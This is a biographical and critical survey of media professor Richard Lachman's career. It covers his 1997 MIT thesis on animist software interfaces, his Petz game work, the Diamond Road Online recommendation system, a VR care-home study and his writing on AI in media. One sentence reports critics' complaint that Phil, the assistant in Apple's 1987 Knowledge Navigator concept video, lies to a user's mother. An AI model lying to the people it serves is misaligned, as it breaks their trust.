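# Richard Lachman: career, research and public commentary on AI

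## Education, industry work and university posts

Richard Lachman is a professor of digital media who writes and speaks about the ethics of artificial intelligence. He teaches at the RTA School of Media, the media production school of Toronto Metropolitan University (Ryerson University until 2022). He studied computer science and interactive media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed virtual pets for home computers in the late 1990s and later worked on interactive documentaries in Canada. Routledge published his book *Digital Wisdom* (2026). He is not the American sociologist Richard Lachmann.

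Most of the firm dates in Lachman's career come from a thesis, game credits and old university calendars. The university's published biographies include almost none, and two of their claims, about a television award and about games that shipped in the millions, need checking.

### MIT and the games industry

Lachman earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering at MIT in 1995. He then joined the Interactive Cinema group at the MIT Media Lab and finished a master's degree in 1997. Glorianna Davenport supervised his thesis, *Animist interface* (1997), a set of experiments in using character animation in computer interfaces.

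His first credited job in games was similar. The MobyGames page *Richard Lachman* lists him as behaviour designer and engineer on *Dogz II: Your Virtual Petz*, released in 1997, the year of the thesis. The Petz programs put an animated dog or cat on the user's screen. By 1999 Lachman was lead designer and lead engineer on two more titles in the series, *Dogz 4* and *Catz 4*.

Lachman joined the Petz series after others had created it and rose to lead two of its later titles. MobyGames lists 89 people in the full credits for *Dogz 4*, including a second designer and a separate technical lead. The credits name Adam Frank, Rob Fulop, Brooke Boynton, Ben Resner and Andrew Stern as the creators of Petz.

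Toronto Metropolitan University states in *Dr. Richard W. Lachman* that his works in the games industry "have shipped millions of copies", but does not name a game. *Richard Lachman*, an undated biography from the International Council of Fine Arts Deans, names Petz and credits him as both its lead designer and lead engineer. It puts worldwide shipments at more than three million units.

The credits support the job titles but not the number of copies shipped, which seems to cover Petz as a whole, including whatever came before *Dogz II*. Nobody gives separate figures for the two titles Lachman led, and "shipped" can include unsold copies in shops. The university's statement is therefore probably true of the series, but it isn't a sales figure for Lachman's own designs. The university adds that the games featured in the *New York Times*, *USA Today* and *Time*, and in an exhibition at the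 American Museum of the Moving Image in New York, again without giving titles or dates.

According to ICFAD, Lachman worked for a startup that Mattel acquired. The *Dogz 4* credits include thanks to "everyone else at Mindscape Entertainment", which suggests that a larger company already owned the team by 1999 and that Mattel was the last in a series of buyers. His credits as a designer and engineer stop after that year. MobyGames has one later entry, a "special thanks" on the 2013 iPad game *Pipe Trouble*. His credited games career covers three titles over two or three years, though MobyGames relies on contributors and may be missing some of his work.

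### Canadian interactive media and the Gemini

The university describes Lachman as a creative and technical consultant on new media projects, mostly in entertainment and transmedia (telling different parts of one story through different media, such as television and a website). It lists his partners as Discovery Channel Canada, the National Film Board, the broadcasters CTV and Citytv, and the Banff Centre for the Arts. ICFAD adds that he led collaborative design exercises with UNICEF, the Toronto film festival TIFF, the publisher Penguin UK, the e-book company Kobo and Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC. Neither biography gives a year or project title for any of this work, so this part of his career is the hardest to place in time.

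*Diamond Road*, a documentary series about the diamond trade, has a copyright date of 2007. Its companion website, *Diamond Road Online*, was an interactive documentary whose viewers chose their own path through the material. *Creating a User-steerable Media Presentation-system* (Lachman and Watson, 2010) describes software of this kind, which was then running as an interactive documentary on the global diamond trade.

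The university calls Lachman a "Gemini-award winning producer" but does not name the category, year or work. The Geminis were Canada's national television awards. The obvious candidate is *Diamond Road*, which won Best Documentary Series at the 23rd Geminis, according to the catalogue of its distributor, Bullfrog Films. However, the catalogue entry credits Robert Lang as producer and Nisha Pahuja as director, and does not mention Lachman. For *Diamond Road Online*, the distributor lists only a Canadian New Media Awards nomination for excellence in news and information.

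According to ICFAD's biography of Lachman, his transmedia work "has garnered a Gemini, CNMA and Webby Honouree awards". CNMA presumably stands for the Canadian New Media Awards, where Bullfrog Films reports a nomination rather than a win. Another project may have won, or Bullfrog may have drawn up its list before the results came out and not updated it. The biography may also list nominations as awards, or credit the series' Gemini to everyone who worked on the project.

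The evidence supports only a narrower claim than the university's phrase, namely that Lachman worked on the interactive side of a project whose television series won a Gemini. Whether he holds a Gemini himself, or produced something that won one, is unconfirmed, and it would be best to ask the university which award it means before repeating the phrase.

### Ryerson and the Australian doctorate

Lachman was teaching at Ryerson University by 2010. The earliest listing is in the 2010–11 undergraduate calendar, where *Faculty/Advisory Council* includes him among the Radio and Television faculty. The university does not give a starting date, so he may have arrived some years earlier.

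The department had close ties to industry. Its advisory council in 2010 included executives from the public broadcasters TVOntario and CBC and from private companies such as Corus Entertainment. By 2013–14 the council had added people from Rogers, Shaw and the CRTC, according to Ryerson University's *Faculty/Advisory Council* for that year. The 2014–15 calendar lists the department as the RTA School of Media, a name that keeps the initials of Radio and Television Arts. It is part of the faculty formerly called Communication and Design and now called The Creative School.

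Ryerson University's *Faculty Credentials and Academic Qualifications* for 2014–15 lists Lachman as an associate professor and director of the Transmedia Research Centre, with two MIT degrees and no doctorate. Several other associate professors at the school had a master's degree as their highest qualification, and one had degrees in law and business.

Toronto Metropolitan University's 2017–18 calendar lists Lachman's doctorate as a ProfD from the University of New England in Australia. A professional doctorate is a research degree for people already established in an occupation, and candidates usually base it on their own practice. One of the university's profiles, *Richard Lachman*, adds the note "PhD Equiv". The university, then called Ryerson, updated its lists of credentials each March, so the University of New England probably awarded the degree between 2014 and 2017.

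ICFAD gives the subject of Lachman's doctorate as software recommendation engines, which use a person's earlier choices to pick what to offer next. This closely matches Lachman and Watson's 2010 article on a system that recommended video sequences to viewers based on what they had already selected. The University of New England keeps the article in its research repository. The article may well have come out of the doctoral work, though its catalogue entry does not connect the two. If it did, Lachman spent at least four years on the degree while holding a university job, which would be ordinary for a professional doctorate.

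### Directing the zones

By 2017–18, Lachman's other title had expanded to director of the "Transmedia Research Centre/Transmedia Zone". In January 2018 he was still its director and an associate professor. The university uses "zone" to mean an incubator, which helps people turn an idea into a working venture. The Transmedia Zone was its incubator for media projects, particularly those that tell a story across several platforms.

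Such incubators belong to a network called Zone Learning, whose ten members have little in common beyond the method. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *John MacRitchie*, they include a Biomedical Zone inside St. Michael's Hospital, a Social Venture Zone for social entrepreneurs, and the DMZ (originally the Digital Media Zone), which the ranking firm UBI Global placed first in the world among university-based business incubators. Their daily work looks much like that of other incubators. At the Venture Zone, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Richard Ebach*, a committee selected 14 startups for a programme called Launch, and Ebach, an entrepreneur-in-residence, advised early-stage founders on product plans, pitches and dealing with customers.

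ICFAD's biography lists Lachman as the network's director and calls the university Ryerson, so he took charge before the university changed its name. Given the title he held in January 2018, he made the move between 2018 and 2022, unless he held both posts at once.

Lachman's duties as director are less clear than the title suggests. MacRitchie leads the Office of Zone Learning, oversees "the institutional strategy and direction" of the same ten zones, and managed their provincial funding in an earlier post. The university does not explain how MacRitchie's job differs from Lachman's. A reasonable guess is that MacRitchie's office handles strategy and administration while Lachman, as a professor, looks after the academic side. The zones can also have their own directors. Hossein Rahnama, for example, was the DMZ's director of research and innovation in 2017–18. The DMZ's ranking is therefore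 weak evidence about Lachman's own work.

Toronto Metropolitan University's pages also give different current ranks for him. The school's page, in a copy from August 2026, lists him as professor, director of Zone Learning and director of Creative Technology Research and Development. The university profile *Richard Lachman* still listed him as "Associate Professor" in July 2026. His entry in the university's directory of experts, also titled *Richard Lachman*, has "Professor" in the heading and "Associate Professor" in the paragraph below it.

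The profiles probably differ because the university pasted one biography into several websites and corrected the copies at different times. On the school's page Lachman is now "an Professor", apparently because someone deleted "Associate" without changing the article. The newest version is the one to use. The profiles also help date his promotion. An earlier *Richard Lachman* profile listed him as associate professor in March 2025, and the school's *Dr. Richard W. Lachman* listed him as professor by June of that year. Because these profiles are updated slowly, June 2025 is only the latest date for the promotion, which may have happened earlier.

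The title of his research directorship is also inconsistent. It is "Creative Technology Research and Development" in the heading of the school's page and "Research Development for The Creative School" in the text below. ICFAD uses the second version with the faculty's old name, so this is probably one post that the university has retitled. The two titles suggest different work. Research development in a university usually means helping colleagues find grants and partners, whereas research and development means making things. The university does not list the duties for either. Lachman also directs the Experiential Media Institute, which the university counts among its research labs and institutes.

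### From documentary to the ethics of AI

The school's page lists Lachman's research interests as convergent media (the merging of once separate media), digital documentary, collaborative work and new forms of storytelling. His listed courses include animation, interactive art and virtual environments. AI is not among the listed interests or courses.

The profile from the graduate programme in which he supervises students, Toronto Metropolitan University's *Richard Lachman*, describes his work differently. It lists ten interests, starting with "Ethics of AI" and including technology ethics and creative AI, and his affiliations include the Labs for Creative AI. Both profiles were online in August 2026, so a student could get quite different ideas of what Lachman works on, depending on which one they found first.

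The school's list is almost certainly the older of the two. It fits Lachman's work of ten years ago, when *Emergent Principles for Digital Documentary* (2016) discussed design strategies for factual work online. ICFAD's Ryerson-era biography also leaves out AI, and instead lists transmedia, documentary, virtual and augmented reality, and collaborative design. The graduate profile cites publications from 2022, so its last revision was in that year or later.

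These lists lag behind Lachman's work, so they don't show when the interest began. He published an essay on ethics education in January 2018 and co-wrote a chapter on AI in media and entertainment in 2020. He also kept his earlier subjects. The graduate programme's list still includes digital storytelling, documentary and collaboration, and the two doctoral committees it names for him dealt with documentary performance and with gender and race in board games.

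## Prototypes and productions: software characters and interactive documentary

Lachman's two best-documented design projects are his 1997 thesis and the documentary *Diamond Road Online*, which opened ten years later. The thesis is about how software should get a person's attention, and the documentary raised the related problem of how software should choose what a person watches next.

### The trouble with a humanlike assistant

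Lachman opens the thesis by asking why people in the 1990s talked of drowning in the internet, when nobody complains of information overload on a walk down a street, despite its huge number of sights, sounds and smells. He argues that people in the street do their own filtering, because they can judge a message partly by how it arrives. A bus roaring round a corner demands more attention than honeysuckle in a hedge. On a computer, a trivial notice and a serious warning usually came in the same kind of text box.

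This problem is more acute for software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf without waiting for each instruction. An agent that sorts mail or monitors a network produces information that the user never requested. Lachman worked on how such programs report to users rather than on their intelligence, and he borrowed from character animation and film.

The usual design at the time was a humanlike assistant. The best-known was Phil, from Apple's 1987 concept video *Knowledge Navigator*. Phil is a photorealistic man on a screen who handles a university professor's work and private life through conversation. Critics found him cold and smug, and one complained that he lies to the professor's mother.

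Lachman thought the video extremely useful but misguided, because it assumed that an agent should be a computer-generated person. Phil's body doesn't match his abilities. A human face suggests human understanding, but as the designer Brenda Laurel had pointed out, Phil performs single tasks without much imagination. The face also adds little, since his gaze, expression and tone of voice hardly change.

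Apple had found the same mismatch in its Guides project, a working system that used video characters, including a frontiersman and a settler woman, to lead users through an encyclopedia of American history. People who were browsing liked the characters, but others tried to give them instructions in ordinary English, which the software could not handle. Lachman suspected that the realistic human figures had led these users to expect that it could.

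His alternative takes its name from animism, the belief that spirits inhabit animals, plants and natural objects. In an animist interface, many simple things on the screen behave as if they were alive, and each conveys a different kind of information. A drooping plant might stand for a failing hard drive. Nobody would expect the plant to know why the drive was failing, or try to discuss the problem with it. A dog works similarly because people already know roughly what dogs can do. Lachman was less keen on Peedy, a Microsoft prototype in which a talking parrot picked out music on request, because "we don't have any familiarity with parrots that can work Jukeboxes".

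Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher on software agents and one of the thesis's readers, said in an interview with Edge that agents don't need a character at all, and that most of those from her own lab had none. Lachman's position falls between hers and Apple's. He wanted software characters to seem alive without imitating a person.

### Design principles

Lachman's first rule is to use the simplest character that can do the job, which he calls "lightweight". A plant can just sway when the agent has nothing to report, but a humanlike figure has a face, hands and posture, and the designer has to do something with them. Microsoft's cartoon genie, which Lachman used in his first prototype, would nod off or scribble a note when idle, and one viewer asked, "Why is he bored? Am I boring him?"

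A character's prominence should also match the importance of its message. A dialogue box is either shown or hidden, but a designer can vary a character's size, opacity, colour, position and movement along a continuous scale. The character can then come forward when its message is urgent and recede as the message loses relevance. Lachman calls this receding "graceful degradation".

Much of what an agent reports doesn't need the user's full attention. Lachman took the idea of background communication partly from Hiroshi Ishii's group at the MIT Media Lab, which was using light, sound and movement in physical rooms to convey information. Peripheral vision is poor at detail, so a finely drawn face is mostly wasted at the edge of the screen, but a change of colour or brightness may still register. The signals are deliberately vague. A user can notice a slight darkening at a glance and ignore it,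 so a false alarm is less disruptive than another box to click away.

The remaining techniques come from film. A sudden close-up can mark a message as important without any gesturing. Light from below can add tension when the user must confirm a risky instruction, and fast cuts might accompany a virus scan. Bruce Blumberg, another of the thesis's readers, later took a similar approach with Tomlinson and Nain, building a system that controls the camera and lights in a three-dimensional world to bring out the emotional content of a scene.

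Sound is the weakest part of the scheme. Lachman thought that music and sound effects could inform users without making them look away from their work, but he ran out of time to explore this. He avoided synthetic speech because research suggested that people find poor audio more distracting than poor pictures.

### Three prototypes

Lachman built three prototypes, designing the second and third in response to the faults of the one before. He called them "functional sketches" and gave them just enough intelligence to produce something to display.

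**The Genie**, the humanlike character, put Microsoft's animated genie on the Windows desktop. One of its two jobs was to announce email. When a message arrived, the mail server stored it as usual, and a script scanned the queue for the sender with the highest priority. A plain text file set the priorities, ranking close friends and Lachman's professor high and busy mailing lists low. The script matched the priority to a reaction and wrote instructions in JavaScript, a programming language for web pages. A browser window on the user's computer constantly checked the server for new instructions and passed them to the genie. For a message from the professor, the genie waved its arms, crossed the desktop to the mail program's icon and stared at it. For a message from a mailing list, it just glanced at the icon.

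The text file stood in for an agent that would learn the user's priorities by observation, so this tested only the presentation. Lachman had the genie move among the user's own icons so that it would seem like a teammate working on the same desktop.

The genie also served as the interface for Maitre-D, a program Lachman was developing to recommend pages on his research group's 819-page website. When the user opened a page, Maitre-D rated the site's other pages using the browsing history and keywords for the current page and the user's interests. The genie did not react to a weak match, nodded for a better one, and waved for a strong one. Clicking on the genie brought up the list of recommended pages.

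Lachman found the subtler gestures ambiguous, since a glance could mean almost anything. The genie also performed each movement only once, so a user who was looking elsewhere missed it. Because the animation came in fixed sequences, he couldn't make the genie glance left and look sad at the same time. More broadly, he concluded that the genie was too elaborate for such simple messages.

**Backgrounds**, at the other extreme, had no character. Lachman replaced the plain desktop background of a Windows NT computer with time-lapse film of city traffic, clouds and stars. Software on the computer measured things like processor load and lost network packets. A second machine, a Silicon Graphics workstation, read those figures, chose the clip and its speed and direction, and blended it into the picture on the monitor. The separate machine mattered because playing video on the first one would have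 added to the load that the video was supposed to show. The traffic turned fast and jittery when the processor was working hard, and the city went dark when the network lagged.

This let the user sense the computer's health continuously without opening a gauge, but it was distracting. The video moved across a large area with what Lachman calls an "almost hypnotic effect", so even unimportant information had a strong visual impact, which broke his own rule. Some of the images he tried, such as a bonfire and a kabuki actor, carried too much meaning of their own. Fire, for example, could make a busy processor seem alarming. He suggested using more neutral images, altering the user's existing background, or building software that could interpret the content of its clips.

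**Mise-en-Scene**, named after the theatrical term for everything placed in a scene, combined character and setting. It used the same two-machine arrangement to draw two three-dimensional shapes that swayed like plants behind the windows on the user's screen. Lachman defined the shapes by mathematical curves so he could change them smoothly while they moved. They could turn spiky to suggest anxiety, or grow a head and body to look at an icon. A steady rise in processor load made the virtual camera zoom in, and a sharp spike made it cut to a close-up. The lighting changed with the time of day, from dawn into night, which Lachman thought might be useful in an office without windows.

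The camera moves proved confusing because a person switching between several programs couldn't tell which one a sudden close-up referred to. The plants were also so much a part of their scene that they couldn't come in front of a window to deliver something urgent, as the genie could, and users lost the sense of having a teammate. Lachman thought the system needed another, freer character for that. The graphics still responded to the same simple machine readings, with no more sophisticated agent behind them.

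### Objections and the study he proposed

Lachman cites two computer scientists who opposed treating software as if it were alive. Ben Shneiderman argued that doing so puts users at the mercy of the machine, when they should feel that they start and control the action. Edsger Dijkstra warned that thinking of machines as people wastes mental effort.

In his thesis, Lachman bases his reply on the work of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass at Stanford. They had repeated more than 50 social science experiments with a computer in place of one of the people, and found that the subjects still showed politeness, reacted to praise and felt part of a team. The subjects responded socially to computers although they didn't believe that computers were people. Lachman concludes that designers may as well work with this tendency.

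This is a better answer to Dijkstra than to Shneiderman. If people respond socially to programs automatically, a designer can't save them much effort by disapproving of it. But someone can be polite to a program and still have no control over it. Lachman's better reply to Shneiderman is background communication, which lets users see what an agent is doing before it needs their approval, though this still gives them information rather than control. Lachman seems to recognize this, since he writes of users feeling in control "or at least well informed", and he ends by admitting that the right balance between user and system is unknown.

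Lachman didn't test any of this on users. The thesis closes with a plan for a study of GuardDog, an unseen dog that would growl, bark, howl or whimper when a web browser met security risks, while the desktop changed colour to match. Participants would visit a series of websites, some of which actually breached security, and rate how safe they felt. A control group would do the same with the browser's ordinary warnings. He also suggested a second task to measure how distracting the dog was. The design is sensible because it would show whether users' sense of safety matched the actual risk.

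Without such a study, the prototypes can't show that anyone but their builder would notice a darkening street, interpret it correctly or get more work done. They do show that the hardware of 1997 could produce these effects, and they exposed some faults that were obvious to their builder. They don't test the design principles independently because, as Lachman explains, the principles came out of the prototypes and he put them first in the thesis only for clarity.

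In several of the published experiments Lachman cites, a face on the screen made an interface more engaging but took up more of the user's attention. In one card game, replacing the face with an arrow let players concentrate on their cards. These results are decent evidence against talking heads, but they don't show whether swaying plants or speeded-up traffic would do better.

### Diamond Road Online

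*Diamond Road Online*, a website that used software to guide viewing, opened to the public in October 2007 alongside the three-part television series by the production company Kensington Communications. Playback's *Rich media on Diamond site* credits Lachman as the site's designer and as online co-producer with David Oppenheim. The site launched with 300 clips, about eight hours of footage. By the following year it had about 400 clips, none longer than three minutes, according to POV Magazine's *The New World of Imaginative Seeing*.

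The producers edited the online version separately from the films and chose different footage for it, so that it wouldn't compete with the broadcasts. Lachman told POV Magazine that the online version was "not a retelling but instead a different presentation of the story". One person could appear in several clips, each showing a different side of them.

On the site, viewers who wanted to "lean back" could let the software pick one clip after another or watch a sequence another user had put together. Those who preferred to "lean forward" could choose each clip themselves, starting from keywords or following a favourite character or theme. They could also rate clips, arrange them into a short documentary of their own and share it.

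In *Diamond Road Online*, Lachman (2008) describes the underlying mechanism as a spreading-activation net, a network of linked items in which choosing one raises the scores of its neighbours. He presents the system as an extension of one that Michael Murtaugh and Glorianna Davenport, Lachman's thesis supervisor, built at MIT.

Davenport and Murtaugh (1995), in *ConText*, give an example from their documentary about a highway project in Boston. Each clip has keywords for its people, places, times and themes, and the software keeps a score for every keyword. In the example, "Nancy Caruso" (a resident) has a score of 100, "North End" (her neighbourhood) has 80, and "protection" (a theme) has 20. A clip with the keywords "Nancy Caruso" and "North End" scores 180. A clip about protection featuring Fred Salvucci, whose score is zero, gets 20. The software plays the first clip and removes it from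 the pool. It then raises the scores of that clip's keywords and lowers all the others, which makes it more likely to choose a related clip next.

A refinement divides each clip's total by its number of keywords, so that general material comes before detail. The Caruso clip then scores 90. A more specific clip, in which she remembers the North End of the 1950s, has two more keywords, "1950s" and "Memory". If both have a value of zero, that clip scores 45 and comes later.

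*Diamond Road Online* added viewers' ratings, sequences of clips and tags based on models of storytelling, so its exact calculations may have differed from those of the Boston system. Its general method is also similar to Maitre-D's, with video clips in place of web pages.

This method risks narrowing what viewers see. If each choice makes similar clips more likely, a viewer who starts with celebrity jewellers could spend a long time among jewellers and never reach the miners, even though the documentary is about how the two are connected. Ratings from other users might make this worse if most people preferred the jewellers. Viewers could use the keyword entry points to reach other clips, but only if they were willing to take an active role.

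Despite the site's emphasis on community, viewers at launch could rearrange the existing clips but not yet upload their own footage, which was planned for later. Kensington brought in outside material through other organisations, including videos about the diamond industry from a member of the online network TakingITGlobal in Sierra Leone. One full-time employee moderated the forums. Lachman called the site "a polished experiment" in his interview with Playback and hoped to use the system for other projects. Viewing was free, so Kensington, which owned the software, expected to make money mainly by adapting it for other sites.

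There is little evidence of how people used it. POV Magazine reported an online community in "250 countries and counting". There are fewer than 250 countries, so the figure probably comes from web traffic statistics that count territories separately, and a visit from a territory doesn't show that a community exists there. Neither magazine reports how many viewers put together their own story, so it's hard to know whether the lean-forward route attracted many people or just a few enthusiasts.

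## Research studies: virtual reality, games and AI in media

Some of Lachman's later research involved trials with people, which his 1997 prototypes did not. Toronto Metropolitan University's graduate profile of him lists seven publications from 2020 to 2022, mostly on virtual reality (VR) and games. The most substantial is a study of virtual travel for older people in residential care.

### Virtual tourism in residential care

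In *Virtual tourism for older adults living in residential care*, Fiocco, Millett and colleagues (2021) asked whether short trips in a VR headset could improve the well-being of people who could no longer travel. Their mixed-methods study combined numerical measures from questionnaires with interviews. It was a pilot, a small trial to see whether a larger one would be worthwhile.

The team emailed 18 homes in the Toronto area, and six agreed to take part. Residents could try a headset at an introductory presentation before deciding whether to join. Of the 25 who joined, seven dropped out, mostly for medical reasons unrelated to the study. One found the headset uncomfortable, one was disappointed by the videos, and one had to leave because of frequent migraines.

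The remaining 18 had an average age of 83.6, and 11 were men. They were unusually educated, and half had graduate degrees. All but one described themselves as former frequent travellers, which is hard to reconcile with the interviews, where more than one person reportedly said they had never left their home town.

Participants came to a lounge in their home three mornings a week for six weeks. They chose from a menu of 18 destinations, including Paris, Egypt, a scuba dive and the International Space Station, and watched a video lasting six to ten minutes. They wore a Samsung Gear VR headset, which uses a mobile phone as its screen, and could look around by turning their heads. On average, they attended just over 17 of the 18 sessions.

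Before and after each video, participants rated how happy, engaged and anxious they felt. They also reported on six symptoms of cybersickness, the motion sickness that VR can cause. At the start and end of the six weeks they completed longer questionnaires on quality of life, social engagement and depression, and at the end they gave an interview.

| Measure | Average before | Average after | p-value |
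|---|---|---|---|
| **Each session** | | | |
| Anxiety | 30.68 | 23.63 | 0.005 |
| Happiness | 69.23 | 74.47 | 0.08 |
| Engagement | 61.14 | 64.63 | 0.12 |
| Fatigue | 0.27 | 0.14 | below 0.001 |
| All six sickness symptoms | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| **Six-week programme** | | | |
| Quality of life (35 to 175) | 107.83 | 121.67 | below 0.001 |
| Social engagement (0 to 13) | 4.00 | 5.22 | 0.02 |
| Depressive symptoms (0 to 15) | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.31 |

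The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the programme made no difference. Fiocco and colleagues counted anything below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, people were less anxious and tired after a session, and they reported better quality of life and more social activity after six weeks. Happiness, engagement and depression did not change significantly.

The team suggested that happiness barely rose because people were already looking forward to the session and had little room to become happier. This isn't very convincing, since the average rating beforehand was 69 and scales of this kind usually run to 100. A sample of 18 may have been too small to detect a five-point rise. Limited room for improvement is a more convincing explanation for the depression result, since most participants had few symptoms to begin with.

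The gain in quality of life is surprisingly large, at about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the residents' starting scores. The questionnaire covers finances, religion, health and the neighbourhood as well as leisure, and a ten-minute tour of Prague can't do much to improve most of these. Residents may have answered more positively after six weeks of attention from the research team, whose members also ran the final assessment. The team planned a sign test for this measure because the scores were not normally distributed, but reported a t-test, which assumes that the changes in score are roughly normal. The gain was consistent enough that it would probably be statistically significant on either test.

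The VR sessions themselves may have inflated the social engagement score. The questionnaire asked how often people had taken part in various activities over the past two weeks, including "other recreational activities". By the end of the study, residents could have counted the VR sessions in that category, which would have raised the score even if nobody saw more of their friends or family. The interviews offer some independent support for the result, since most participants said the trips gave them something to talk about with other people.

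Fiocco and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not correct for making many comparisons. They reported 13, counting each sickness symptom separately. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false positive would be almost 50%. With a simple correction, dividing the 0.05 threshold by 13, the results for fatigue and quality of life would still be significant. Anxiety would narrowly miss the threshold, and social engagement would miss it clearly.

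The lack of a control group is more serious, because a statistical correction can't fix it. Anxiety might fall after ten minutes of sitting quietly with headphones on, whatever the headset showed. The team called for randomized trials comparing the headset with the homes' standard activities. A comparison with the same films on an ordinary television would also help show whether the immersion matters or just the change of scene.

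The team was pleased to find so little cybersickness, which earlier research had not examined directly in older people using immersive VR. But the study excluded people who reported frequent migraines or a tendency to motion sickness, and omitted data from those who withdrew. The overall symptom score fell mainly because people felt less tired. Nausea, headache, eyestrain and dizziness all rose very slightly, though none of the changes was significant. This is decent evidence that older people without those risks can tolerate short VR videos, but a home couldn't assume that all its residents would. Participants also had to pass a test of mental functioning, so the results don't cover people with significant dementia.

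The interviews show more about why people liked the programme. Several participants described it as a break from a monotonous routine, and one 90-year-old woman noticed her pain less while watching. Some enjoyed revisiting places they knew, though two were sad that they could no longer go in person. An 83-year-old man was more reserved, calling VR a tool that "does not cure depression, or anxiety".

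Participants also complained that many videos did not identify the buildings on screen, and most wanted longer visits. One woman thought the Hong Kong film's Johnny Cash soundtrack was completely wrong for the place. These comments may be the most useful part of the study for anyone making such films, and they don't depend on a control group.

Lachman is the last of seven authors, who came from psychology, retail management and the RTA School of Media. In some fields the last author is the senior researcher who led the work, but the first author, Alexandra Fiocco, seems more likely to have led this study because she had run an earlier focus group on why people in these homes had stopped travelling. The paper has no breakdown of who did what. The team used existing footage, so Lachman did not direct new films, but his documentary experience would have been relevant to choosing the videos.

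### Smaller projects

The other VR and game projects are mainly designs, and there is no published evidence that any of them improved anyone's health or skills.

Lachman advised Montenegro Jaramillo's master's project, *Teaching Emotional Regulation and Awareness Through a VR-Based Rhythm Game* (2020), which proposed a game for high-school students. The game was meant to complement school programmes that teach students to identify and manage their emotions. Players would practise relaxation techniques and learn to recognize and express feelings through music and rhythm. Montenegro Jaramillo argues for the design on the grounds that teenagers like both VR and music, that music conveys emotion without much explanation, and that a virtual setting is a safe place to practise.

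These points are reasonable, but they only justify trying the game. A student might enjoy it and get better at hitting the beat without becoming any calmer in an argument. Montenegro Jaramillo describes a proposal, with no test of whether students learned to regulate their emotions. Lachman was the last of three authors on a six-page 2022 conference paper about the game.

TOMO VOX is a game for children in voice therapy. Lachman co-wrote a short paper on it in 2022 with Chan, Chandross and Cober. The project appears to have grown out of a master's project at the university, *Cozy Games and Character-Driven Storyworlds*, which has almost the same title and subject. Voice therapists have far fewer games and other media to use with children than therapists who treat speech or language. In the exercises, the child makes a sound with the mouth or vocal tract partly closed, for example by using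 a straw. The exercises need regular practice, which young children may find dull.

The game gives the exercises a story in which children become "Trainers" who use a real cup, straw or tissue to befriend imaginary creatures. "Cozy" refers to making players feel safe, which matters in therapy because a stressed child may be less willing to practise. The plan was to start with paper prototypes and revise them with advice from specialists. *studio amiko inc*, a project summary from Mitacs, a Canadian organization that funds research placements, describes the same work in nearly the same words and names the company Studio Amiko as the partner.

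The case for TOMO VOX depends on two assumptions, that a better story makes children practise more and that more practice improves their voices. Therapists' feedback can help test the first assumption, since they know what children will put up with. The project's plan did not include the trial needed to test the second, which would measure children's voices before and after treatment, preferably against the same exercises without the game.

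According to its title, the remote anxiety study by Tomasi and colleagues (2021) used VR at a distance to investigate "anxiety-related phenotypes", meaning observable traits connected with anxiety. It was a feasibility study, which tests whether a method is practical, for example whether people can use the equipment at home and whether the data are good enough to analyse. Success would therefore not show that VR reduces anxiety. Lachman was the fifth of seven authors. The university lists the study as forthcoming at a psychiatry congress and gives no results.

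*Stories Incarnate* (2021), by Samek, Tibu, Lachman and Mazalek, is about designing interactive stories for live audiences. "Embodied" in its subtitle means that people might affect a story by moving or handling objects as well as by making choices on a screen. The subject is similar to Lachman's earlier work on interactive documentary, except that a live audience shares one performance. It is a design paper, like the work on the rhythm game and TOMO VOX but unlike the care-home study.

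### AI in media before ChatGPT

Lachman is first author of only one of the seven listed publications, a 2020 book chapter on AI. In *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Media and Entertainment*, Lachman and Joffe survey the commercial uses of AI in film, television, streaming, games, music and journalism, leaving aside experiments in fine art. Although Lachman was doing a lot of work on VR at the time, they argue that the public was paying attention to VR and augmented reality when the more important change was in how companies made media. Much of this change was hard for audiences to see because it happened before or after filming.

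The chapter starts with prediction and recommendation. People had so much to watch, read and play that it was hard to find an audience for any single work, and the traditional gatekeepers had lost some of their influence. AI could help companies track people's interests, suggest things they might like and eventually generate material for individual tastes. Lachman already knew this subject from building recommendation systems himself.

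Lachman and Joffe then discuss how AI is used to make media. They identify advertising and social media as major drivers of the technology, with products that range from audience analysis to generating entire pieces of content. This helps explain why the chapter covers both recommendation and production. A company that knows what each person clicks on has a good reason to produce more of it, and if software can do that cheaply, the company no longer needs one film or advertisement to suit everyone.

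Their concerns include ethics, fairness and whether people will trust machine-generated content. They also discuss using AI to track representation in media, for instance by counting how often different groups appear on screen. This could reveal unnoticed bias, though the software may recognize some groups less accurately than others. Another problem is that recommendation systems can become gatekeepers too. If a streaming service decides what most of its viewers see first, a small producer who no longer needs a television commissioner's approval may depend on the service's ranking formula instead.

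The chapter came out two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, anyone has been able to produce text, pictures, music or video by typing a request, so AI production is no longer hidden inside the industry. AI was also a central issue in the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors.

Lachman and Joffe were right to take production more seriously than headsets, and trust has become a more pressing question. Their survey is now too old to be a guide to what the technology can do, and is mainly useful as evidence that Lachman was writing about AI in media before it became a popular subject.

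### *Collective Wisdom* and later work

*Collective Wisdom* (MIT Press, 2022) is about people creating work together, including within communities and with algorithms. The university lists 17 authors, starting with Katerina Cizek and William Uricchio, and Lachman is sixteenth. The subject suits his background in documentary and AI, but the university does not state what he contributed, so he may not have written the material on algorithms.

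The university's list stops in 2022, but nobody seems to have updated it since, so it doesn't show that Lachman stopped doing research then. His 2026 book, *Digital Wisdom*, is the only later scholarly publication that can be confirmed.

### What the research qualifies him to discuss

Lachman can speak from experience about designing interactive media and working with psychologists, therapists and educators who want to use it. He has also built recommendation systems and surveyed the use of AI in the media business, so he has a good basis for discussing both. The care-home study gives him some experience of research with human participants, but it is weak evidence that VR improves well-being.

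None of the listed publications is a technical study of training modern AI models or making them safe, and none measures how chatbots or social media affect their users. Lachman relies on other people's research for those subjects, as most commentators do. His views on ethics and regulation may still be well argued, but his own experiments don't settle them.

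## Public arguments: ethics education, AI and user agency

Lachman's earliest known public argument about technology and ethics is the January 2018 essay *STEAM not STEM* (Lachman, 2018). In it, he called for science and engineering students to study ethics through the arts and humanities. The essay appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers with help from professional journalists.

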